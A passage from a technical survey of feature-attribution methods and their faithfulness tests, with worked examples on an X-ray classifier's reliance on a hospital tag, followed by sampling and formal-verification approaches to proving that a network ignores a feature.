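Heatmaps explain a model's outputs on inputs that someone already has, so they arguably add little to examining how the model handles those inputs. For example, sorting the COVID-19 classifier's errors by source revealed the same weakness that BiLRP did. But sorting requires knowing each image's source, and BiLRP did not need that information.

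A more serious limit is that heatmaps can't reveal reliance on a feature that appears in none of the images in the collection. If no test X-ray shows a pacemaker, no heatmap of those X-rays will highlight one, even if the network would diagnose pneumonia in every patient who has one. Heatmaps can give researchers ideas for new inputs, as the horse heatmaps led them to paste the tag onto a car. But these inputs only recombine things in the existing images, and a network in use will receive images that contain other things.

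### Do heatmaps highlight whatever stands out?

Copyright tags and most markers on X-rays are bright shapes with sharp edges. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether heatmaps highlight watermarks because a model has learned to use them or because they are conspicuous.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks from five random starts on each of five splits of the data. The table gives the networks' average AUCs.

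| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut. If heatmaps reflected this, they should have given the watermark much more importance in those networks than in the others. To check, the team computed heatmaps with IG, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP and the older deconvolution method. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

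This ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it, whichever dataset the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training data (confounded or balanced) accounted for only 2% or 3%. These percentages pool images with and without the watermark, which makes the effect of training look smaller than it would on watermarked images alone. An edge-detection filter, which does not use a network, also highlighted the watermark.

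Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend far more on salience than on what the model has learned. But they tested whether attributions track information about the label, and a network can respond to a watermark that carries no such information. The networks trained without watermarks evidently responded to it, since their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. A high score for the watermark in those networks may therefore be correct.

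The balanced networks had nearly the same AUC on all three test sets, which suggests that the watermark had little influence on their answers. Yet their heatmaps looked much like those of the confounded networks, so an engineer who saw a bright watermark in a heatmap could not have told which kind of network produced it.

In a second experiment, the team trained and tested networks on the same pictures with the colours encoded in reverse, so that small numbers stood for bright pixels. The networks performed about as well as before, and the confounded ones still relied on the watermark. But in those networks, IG, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area *less* relative importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. One likely reason, at least for IG, is that pixels close to the baseline tend to get small scores, and the usual default baseline is zero.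 The same shortcut can therefore score high or low depending on the colour encoding.

These results weaken the horse heatmaps as evidence, because a conspicuous tag might have lit up even if the model didn't use it. The conclusion still holds because the researchers also tested it by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere. Salience alone also doesn't explain why the tag dominated the Fisher vector model's heatmap but not the deep network's on the same photograph, although the two models differ too much for this to be a clean comparison. Salience may explain why people found this shortcut first. People are less likely to notice shortcuts that blend into the image, like the blur in the planted experiments.

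### Proposing shortcuts and then testing them

If the follow-up test is what proves reliance, the candidate shortcuts don't have to come from attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) get them from a language model. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

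The language model reads batches of unlabelled pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. It produced 625 candidates. The pipeline removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. It then checked which patterns predicted a label, first on one part of the data and then on another, and kept the best 10.

To test whether the classifier used each of the 10 patterns, the pipeline had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A second language model checked the meaning, and code checked that the pattern was gone. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

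Nine of the 10 patterns passed for the classifier BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label in the data.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal (percentage points) | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
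| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Other evidence suggests that the verified patterns are real shortcuts. Training BERT to depend less on them raised its accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test set designed to make the word-overlap shortcut fail.

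The failure to verify the pattern in the last row is weak evidence that the classifiers don't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model, but the average drop of 7.4 points is well above their threshold and close to the drop for negation, which passed. The pattern apparently failed only the significance test, and there may have been too few examples, since it occurs in just 1% of contradictions.

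In film reviews, the pipeline found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that strongly predicted the sentiment. It tested 13 such patterns on BERT across two datasets and verified none, with average changes below 1 percentage point. This shows only that BERT depended little on those particular words when the opinion stayed the same. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because the rewriting had to preserve the sentiment and could replace a removed word with another expression of the same opinion.

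The edits have limits too. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 did not keep the correct label. Rewriting a sentence can also change more than the target pattern, and the pipeline often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change may exaggerate the effect of any one pattern.

UNMASK can test only patterns that someone can write as a short piece of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or writing style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench2, a dataset for testing models that rate chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical filter. They note that this part may contain no surface shortcuts, or may contain some that their patterns can't express.

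## Would passing a faithfulness test make an attribution reliable?

A developer may argue that people can trust a near-zero score without further experiments because the attribution method did well in faithfulness tests. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's behaviour. This definition doesn't specify which inputs count or how to measure the agreement, so researchers use "faithfulness" for several different measurements.

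An explanation can also agree with the model without being informative. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a simple classifier together with the region of inputs in which it should match the model. If the region contains only the patient's X-ray, an explanation that repeats the model's diagnosis matches perfectly but adds nothing to that diagnosis. Günther and colleagues likewise object that a faithful explanation may be trivial, so they ask for informative ones.

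### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the tester replaces an image's features one at a time with a neutral value such as black, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and runs the model after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve of outputs. A small area is good because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts from the blank image and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

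A good result shows that erasing the top features has a large effect, but not that erasing the bottom features would have none. The first section's example used the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, and IG gave the features scores of 1 and 0. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and deleting $x_2$ afterwards changes nothing, so no ranking could get a better deletion score. But deleting $x_2$ on its own would also lower the output from 1 to 0. The test misses this because it deletes $x_2$ only after deleting $x_1$ has already lowered the output to 0.

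Deletion tests also ignore everything between a complete feature and an absent one. Recall the altered X-ray model from the third section,

$$f(a,t) = 0.5a + 0.4t^2 + 0.5\max(0,\; 0.8 - t),$$

for an image with opacity $a = 0.6$ and tag brightness $t = 1$. SHAP and IG give the tag a score of 0 and the opacity a score of 0.3. Deleting the opacity first takes the output from 0.7 to 0.4, where it stays when the tag goes too. Deleting the tag first leaves the output at 0.7. The ranking that puts the tag last therefore gets the best possible score, for insertion as well as deletion, although fading the tag to 0.8 lowers the output to 0.556.

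### Removing features and retraining

An X-ray with large black patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the patches themselves. Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels in each with an average value, and trained a new network on the altered images. An attribution method passes if removing its highest-scoring pixels lowers the new network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. In their experiments, gradients, IG and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

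Passing ROAR shows that the removed pixels contained information about the label that a new network could not recover from the rest of the image. That is mainly a fact about the data. The original network affects the result only through its heatmaps, because nobody runs it on the altered images. Two networks with the same heatmaps therefore get the same result, even if one relies on the tag and the other doesn't.

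ROAR can also give a correct heatmap a low score. Suppose again that every X-ray has both a metal token and a printed label, either of which identifies the hospital, and that the network uses only the token. A correct heatmap highlights only the token. When the researchers remove the token and retrain, the new network uses the label instead and is almost as accurate as the original. A heatmap that wrongly highlighted both would score higher, because removing both would reduce accuracy more.

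### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled ones. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when they randomized the higher layers, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

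Failing this check is a serious fault, because a map that stays the same when the network loses the ability to do its task can't show how the network does that task. Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights. If a method passes, so does a modified version that gives each pixel the score of its mirror image on the other side of the picture, because the modified maps change just as much when the weights change. But the modified method's score for the tag describes the opposite corner.

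Passing the check does not guarantee that a method will reveal a spurious feature. Plain gradients passed it in 2018 but did badly at revealing the blurred backgrounds in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from what the attribution methods are trying to match. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes each of eight methods as a search for the linear function $g$ that best fits the model $f$ on altered copies of the input $x$:

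$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

The random quantity $\xi$ determines how each copy differs from $x$, and $\ell$ measures the error of the fit. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the scores. The table lists the choices that produce five of the methods, with a baseline of zero for IG and KernelSHAP.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear function has to match |
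|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add noise that is close to zero | The model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | The model's slopes |
| IG | Multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | The model's slopes |
| LIME | Set random features to zero, with more weight on small changes | The model's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | The model's outputs |

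The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem for such explanations. If $d$ is the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs, then every linear explanation has an error of at least $d$ at some input. The explanation is therefore unfaithful in any neighbourhood that contains that input, even if it fits well in its own neighbourhood.

For example, suppose a one-feature model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until $t = 2$. Any straight-line approximation is off by at least 0.25 somewhere on this path. The gradient at $t = 2$ gives a flat line that is exact near that input but off by 1 at $t = 0$. IG averages the slope over the whole path and gets 0.5. The line with that slope through the two ends of the path is off by 0.5 at $t = 1$.

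One of the paper's experiments comes close to the engineer's question because it tests the features with the *lowest* scores. The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, altered the lowest-scoring features in 100 test inputs, and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and IG were among the best at identifying features with little effect when the researchers set the features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. A developer could therefore make either group of methods look more faithful by choosing the test.

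Some recent studies avoid this problem by comparing scores with a known answer, as in the experiments on constructed images and on features inside GPT-2 in the sixth section. Even if scores correlate highly with effects, a few features could have low scores and large effects, and a spurious feature could be one of them.

One kind of faithfulness would limit how much the tag can affect the model's output. Suppose a linear function $g$ is within $e$ of the model at *every* input in a region and has a coefficient of zero for the tag. Changing only the tag within the region then changes the model's output by at most $2e$, because $g$ stays the same and the model can differ from it by up to $e$ in opposite directions before and after the change. The parabola $5(t - 0.1)^2$ from the fourth section reaches this limit. SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0 at $t = 0.1$, and the best flat line between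 −0.1 and 0.3 is wrong by up to 0.1, while the output changes by up to 0.2.

A small *average* error gives no such protection, because the error can still be large for a few images, as the fifth section showed. Bounding the error at every input requires formal verification, which means proving the bound for the network itself.

### Which features does a prediction need?

A group of researchers who work on formal logic judge attributions by a stricter standard. They call a set $S$ of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever values the others take:

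$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone cannot change the prediction. If it could, the other features together would not be sufficient, so every sufficient set would have to include that feature, making it relevant.

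Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a small classifier for which SHAP fails to meet this standard. The classifier has four yes-or-no features. In an X-ray version of the example, three features indicate whether each of three lung regions is clear, and the fourth indicates whether the image has a tag. The classifier outputs 1, for pneumonia, if the tag is present and exactly one region is cloudy, and 0 otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva criticise SHAP further in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024).

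In a tagged image whose three regions are all clear, the output is 0. The three clear regions guarantee this output, with or without the tag. If we leave out any region, it could be cloudy and the output could be 1. The three regions are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the tag is irrelevant.

The SHAP scores use a baseline in which all 16 combinations of the features appear equally often. The table shows how much the average output changes when the tag is added to the known features.

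| Regions already known to be clear | Average output, tag unknown | Average output, tag known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives the four rows equal weight, so the tag's score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. By completeness, all four scores add up to 0 − 3/16. Each of the three regions gets an equal share of the remainder, about −0.120, so the irrelevant tag has the largest score in absolute value.

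This is not rare among small functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Their counts imply a lower rate for individual predictions, about 10%. Few trained models resemble a random function of four bits, but *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports poor rankings on every dataset it tested.

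The tag's high score does not mislead the engineer, however. The classifier can't diagnose pneumonia without the tag, so it does rely on the tag, though not for this patient. As the fifth section explained, a non-zero SHAP score proves that the model relies on the feature somewhere on the extended support. The score misleads only someone who wants to know what this patient's diagnosis depends on.

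The opposite error is worse for the engineer. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, which can again be a tag and the state of the lungs. The model outputs 1 whenever the tag is present. Without the tag, it outputs 1.5 if the lungs are cloudy and −0.5 if they are clear. For a tagged image with cloudy lungs, removing the tag raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while clearing the lungs changes nothing. Yet if all four combinations are equally common in the baseline, SHAP gives the tag a score of 0 and the lungs a score of 0.25, which reverses their actual importance for this image. The paper also describes a continuous model with the same fault, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

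### Corrected scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same team (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley values but argues that the fault lies in the average output $v_S$, the quantity that SHAP divides among the features. They replace $v_S$ with a number that is 1 if the set $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A feature's corrected score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

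In the example with three lung regions, the corrected scores are 1/3 for each region and 0 for the tag. In the example with two features, they are 1 for the tag and 0 for the lungs. The corrected scores always add up to 1, not to the output minus the baseline average, so they aren't complete and the impossibility theorem doesn't cover them.

An exact zero from this method is evidence that one prediction doesn't depend on the tag, but the model may still use the tag for other predictions. For example, the tag's corrected score is 0 for the patient with clear lungs, yet the tag determines the diagnosis of every patient with one cloudy region. For a classifier, relevance also concerns only the predicted class, so an irrelevant tag could still change the predicted probability.

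Exact zeros are also computationally hard to establish. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Computing a score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones must be at least as hard, because the score would reveal whether a feature is relevant.

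The team's software, nuSHAP, avoids this problem for complex models by using only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features is sufficient, which makes a score of zero weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. For example, if every image in the sample has the tag, the tag gets a score of zero however the model uses it. nuSHAP also estimates the scores from random orders of the features, with an error tolerance of 0.0015 in the team's experiments. If a prediction depended on 1,000 features together, each would have a corrected score of 0.001, which is within that tolerance of zero.

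Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when the top features match perfectly. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for personal incomes and 0.0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings, which fits the digits result better than the iris result. They also call for a reassessment of the most significant published findings that rest on SHAP. The low overlaps show that the choice of method matters, but not which ranking better describes a model's behaviour beyond the sample.

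### Checking explanations from outside

All these tests require running the model or computing its attributions. A regulator or a group of patients may receive only the model's decisions and its developer's explanations, and the developer may have a reason to hide the tag's role. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much data such outsiders would need to tell whether the explanations are honest.

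Their auditor receives a random sample of inputs, each with the model's decision and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier, and its local loss is the share of cases in the region where the classifier disagrees with the model. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold, such as 5%.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region, and these may be very rare. Suppose that each region contains one in a million X-rays and that the auditor has 10,000. On average, the sample then contains only 0.01 other X-rays from an explanation's region. That gives about 100 comparisons across the whole sample, nearly all in different regions. The auditor could use them to estimate an average error rate of, say, 10%, but could not tell whether every explanation is wrong in 10% of its region or a tenth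 of the explanations are wrong everywhere in theirs. If explanations may be wrong in at most 5% of their regions, all of them fail in the first situation and only a tenth fail in the second.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, and that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large. But with many features, the regions are often tiny. For example, a box that covers the middle half of the data on each of 30 independent features contains only about one case in a billion.

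They also stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, if the hospital's metal token and printed label always occur together, an explanation that credits the label is consistent with the model's output on every X-ray in the data, even if the model uses only the token. Testing more X-rays in which the two occur together would not reveal the error.

SHAP scores don't fit this framework because they come with no region or simple classifier to check. Outsiders can test them for completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output minus a fixed average. But a dishonest developer can easily pass this test. In the first section's example, the tag had a score of 0.4 and the opacity 0.3. The developer could report 0 for the tag and 0.7 for the opacity without changing the sum.

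Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, such as its full specification or even its training data. An auditor with that access could add the tag to an X-ray and run the model, without having to trust the developer's scores.

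## What evidence can show that a feature is not used?

An engineer who can run the pneumonia network can test its response to the tag directly. In the third section, an added term gave the tag a score of zero on an X-ray with an output of 0.7. Fading the tag from 1 to 0.9 lowers that model's output to 0.624, so one extra run shows that the output depends on the tag despite the zero score.

Showing that the output never changes is harder, because no finite list of runs covers every possible tag. To generalise from the runs, the engineer needs a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input, or a random sample of realistic cases. Alternatively, the engineer can prove from the network's weights that the output never changes, or control what the network receives.

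### Repeated queries

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test that runs the network on $n$ copies of the X-ray, each with a tag brightness chosen at random from a range of length $\delta$. The test flags the network if any output differs from the output for the original X-ray. If the output is constant over the range, the test never flags the network, so the test's specificity is 1.

The sensitivity depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose that at some brightness the output differs from the original by at least $\varepsilon$. The output cannot return to its original value within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$, so it differs throughout a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$ around that brightness. A random query lands in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and the test fails only if all $n$ queries miss it:

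$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

This is Theorem 5.1 of the impossibility paper. (The paper's main text describes a test that flags a model only when an output exceeds $\varepsilon$, which would always miss a model whose output peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$. The proof correctly uses a test that flags any output above zero.)

With $p$ features, a query must be close to the peak in all of them at once, so the probability becomes $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels. They take $L = 1$ and look for a change of 1% in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%. The probability per query is then $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, and a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 queries. (The paper says roughly 20,000.)

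However, this calculation assumes that the whole region around the peak lies inside the box of allowed changes. If the output peaks in a corner of the box, only half of the stretch lies inside it for each feature. The base then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the probability per query falls to $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million. Because sensitivity is a worst-case rate, it has to be calculated for a peak in a corner. The engineer therefore needs about 22 million queries instead of 22,000, which would give a sensitivity of only 0.2%.

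Evenly spaced queries work much better than random ones here. Dividing each pixel's range of 0.05 into three equal parts and querying the midpoints gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Every point in the box is within 0.0084 of a query in every pixel. If the output differs by 0.01 somewhere, it still differs by at least 0.0016 at the nearest query, so the test has perfect sensitivity.

No method can do much better. Theorem D.2 covers any way of choosing queries, including methods that use earlier answers and gradients to choose the next query:

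$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} - 1 \le \frac{n}{\lfloor L\delta/(2\varepsilon)\rfloor^{p}}.$$

The symbol $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem by dividing the box into cubes, each just large enough to contain one peak. If the method makes far fewer queries than there are cubes, it will probably miss some cube when it runs on a constant network. A network with its only peak in that cube would give the same answers to those queries as the constant network.

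In the ten-pixel example, three cubes fit along each side of the box, because peaks can lie on its edge with part of their cube outside. That makes 59,049 cubes in all, so 90% sensitivity requires at least about 53,000 queries. No method can therefore guarantee 90% sensitivity with 22,000 queries, and the evenly spaced test is close to the best possible.

For a tag of 100 pixels, the number of cubes in the theorem is $2^{100}$, so reaching a sensitivity of 90% takes about $10^{30}$ queries. At a billion queries a second, that would take more than 30 trillion years. Choosing the queries more cleverly cannot help, because the bound applies to every method that only runs the network and reads its gradients.

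The engineer can test far fewer inputs by varying only the brightness of the whole tag, which is one feature instead of 100. With $L = 10$, 21 evenly spaced brightness levels are enough to rule out a change of 0.05 as the tag fades from 1 to 0.8. But this result does not apply to a tag that is half covered or has a different shape.

The engineer also has to know $L$. Otherwise, they can't rule out a narrow spike in the output between any two queries. They have to get a safe value from the network's weights or from someone they trust, and that value is often much larger than the true one. In the ten-pixel example, $L = 1$ means that moving all ten pixels by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01. A network that added up the ten pixels would have $L = 10$. Even with $L = 2$, the evenly spaced test needs six levels per pixel, or about 60 million runs.

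### Random swaps

An engineer who doesn't need a worst-case guarantee can do without $L$. Choose an X-ray at random, replace its tag with one from another randomly chosen X-ray, and record whether the prediction changes by more than, say, 0.05. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of all such swaps, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $q$ that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

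$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 3,000 trials shows a change, the upper bound on how often changes occur is about 0.1%. If one trial shows a change, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels in the tag. A spike in 100 dimensions can defeat the worst-case test, but if random swaps almost never hit it, patients' tags that vary in the same way will almost never hit it either. But the bound applies only to that distribution of X-rays and tags, so it doesn't cover a token design that the hospital buys next year or tags that someone alters deliberately.

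The trials can also miss reliance on the tag in rare groups. Suppose the network relies on the tag only for patients with a certain type of pacemaker, who appear in 1 in 2,000 X-rays. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 trials include none of them. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, but it would not rule out reliance on the tag for those patients.

The trials must also be independent. Ten swaps for each of 300 patients don't count as 3,000 trials, because a network that ignores one tag on a patient's X-ray may well ignore the other nine. Counting patients instead of swaps gives a bound of about 1%.

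A tag is easy to swap because it has clear edges, but features such as a person's eyebrow shape are harder to change on their own. Chen and colleagues, who use an image generator to vary such features, acknowledge that it can't separate them perfectly, so adding glasses may also alter the shading nearby. A change in the output might then come from the shading. In principle, the altered shading could also cancel the effect of the glasses.

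Some verification software offers sampling as a fallback for large networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of the same name, which can run a network on 9,230 random inputs and calculate a set that should contain at least 99.9% of future outputs, with 99.9% confidence. They used it to check three properties of an object detector, each in about two minutes. Counting gives a similar guarantee, because if about 6,900 swaps produce no change, the rate of change is at most 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. With either method, the remaining 0.1% could include the cases that matter most.

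### Bounds from the weights

An engineer who has the weights can calculate what the network does for every tag in a range at once. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in the network by a lower and an upper bound. Take a small network whose only input is the brightness of the tag, $t$, between 0 and 1:

$$f(t) = \text{ReLU}(2 + 0.1t) - \text{ReLU}(1 - 0.1t).$$

The input to the first unit lies between 2.0 and 2.1, and the input to the second between 0.9 and 1.0. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The difference is smallest when the first unit is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, and largest in the opposite case:

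$$2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0 \;\le\; f(t) \;\le\; 2.1 - 0.9 = 1.2.$$

This proves that varying the tag within the range cannot change the output by more than 0.2. The proof covers every value of $t$ without sampling or assumptions about $L$. The bounds are also exact here because the function simplifies to $1 + 0.2t$.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide, though. If the second unit is $\text{ReLU}(1 + 0.1t)$ instead, its output lies between 1.0 and 1.1, and the same calculation gives a difference between 0.9 and 1.1. The difference is actually always 1, because the two terms in $t$ cancel. The network doesn't use the tag, but interval arithmetic can't show this because it treats the two units as varying independently, when both depend on the same $t$.

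Symbolic bounds solve this problem by keeping $t$ as a variable for as long as possible. For the second network they give $(2 + 0.1t) - (1 + 0.1t) = 1$. They become inexact when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because the ReLU then bends within the range. Software deals with this by splitting the range into smaller parts and bounding each one.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use this approach to check individual fairness. In their definition, a classifier is individually fair if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes its decision. This is a claim of no global reliance, about decisions instead of numerical outputs. Their example is a network that accepts a job applicant if

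$$0.2\,\text{ReLU}(2s + 0.5g + 1.2e) - \text{ReLU}(-0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e) > 0,$$

where $s$ is an interview score from 1 to 5, $g$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, and $e$ is 0 to 5 years of experience.

Over all applicants, the bounds on the left-hand side are −0.2 and 2.64 for women, and −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so they don't show whether gender can change the decision. The software then splits the applicants by score. For scores of 4 and 5, the lower bounds are 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, so the network accepts all of these applicants, and gender can't change the decision. This certifies 12 of the 30 combinations of score and experience. After another split, the software also certifies the 6 combinations with a score of 3, which brings the certified share to 60%.

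The scores of 1 and 2 include unfair cases. For example, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the network accepts a woman but rejects a man. Checking all 30 combinations by hand shows that it treats men and women differently in 6 of them, so the true share of fair combinations is 80%. The certified share is always a lower bound, and further splits can bring it closer to the true share.

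### From one input to all inputs

Most verification software tests robustness, which means that every input in a small region gets the same decision. For a single X-ray, that is nearly the claim the engineer needs. The region consists of copies of the X-ray in which only the tag varies, and a proof of robustness shows that no tag in that region changes the diagnosis. (To show that the predicted probability also stays nearly constant, the engineer would ask for bounds on the output.)

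To show that a classifier ignores the tag on all X-rays, the software has to compare pairs of X-rays that differ only in the tag. Testing for robustness across all X-rays would not work, because a classifier would pass only if it gave every X-ray the same diagnosis, which would make it useless. To compare the pairs, researchers join two copies of the network that share every input except the tag, and look for a case in which their outputs differ.

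*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) formulates the search for such a pair as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The solver either certifies fairness or returns two individuals whom the network treats differently. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), also builds a double network and searches for such pairs.

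### How large can the network be?

For claims about one input, verifiers can now attempt fairly large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 tools. One set of problems tests whether changing a single pixel, several pixels or the whole image can cause VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, to classify an image wrongly. Across all the networks in the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

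Many of these problems allow only tiny changes, such as one grey level out of 255. A hospital tag can change from black to white, a much larger range, and bounds generally become looser as the range grows. Transformers are also hard to verify, so one benchmark uses two vision transformers cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. NNV3 doesn't yet support attention, the central component of language models.

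Verifiers can leave many cases undecided even when networks are trained to be easy to verify. One benchmark in the competition comes from six such image classifiers. Its designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier reached no verdict on 5% of the images overall, and on 14% for the hardest network.

Claims about all inputs are much harder to prove. According to Kim and colleagues, the earlier tool Fairify could certify only networks with up to 100 neurons. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier study certified none of the 25 classifiers it checked for individual fairness. The study found counterexamples for 19 and reached no verdict on the other 6. FairQuant often finishes in seconds where Fairify times out after 30 minutes, and it reports the certified share of inputs when it can't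 certify them all.

NNV3 includes a fairness check for individual people. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on census data with two small networks, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. The check certified that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the prediction for 89% and 87% of the people, in less than a second each. If the attribute has only two values, running the network once with each value would show the same thing.

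A certificate is more useful when the other features can also vary. When Tumlin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.10 in those features, the certified shares fell to 22% and 27%, and the network with 50 hidden neurons took 99 seconds per person. These lower shares don't measure reliance on the sensitive attribute, because changes in the other features can legitimately change the prediction.

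An engineer who wants to certify the pneumonia network for all X-rays must also define which images count as X-rays. Verifiers usually work with boxes, in which each pixel can take any value in a range. Nearly every image in such a box is visual noise, so a proof could fail because the network responds to the tag in images that no scanner would produce.

### Can the engineer trust a certificate?

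A certificate is only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an incorrect result or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did this once, and an early prototype did it 955 times. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers, so rounding can change the outcome in a case very close to the limit.

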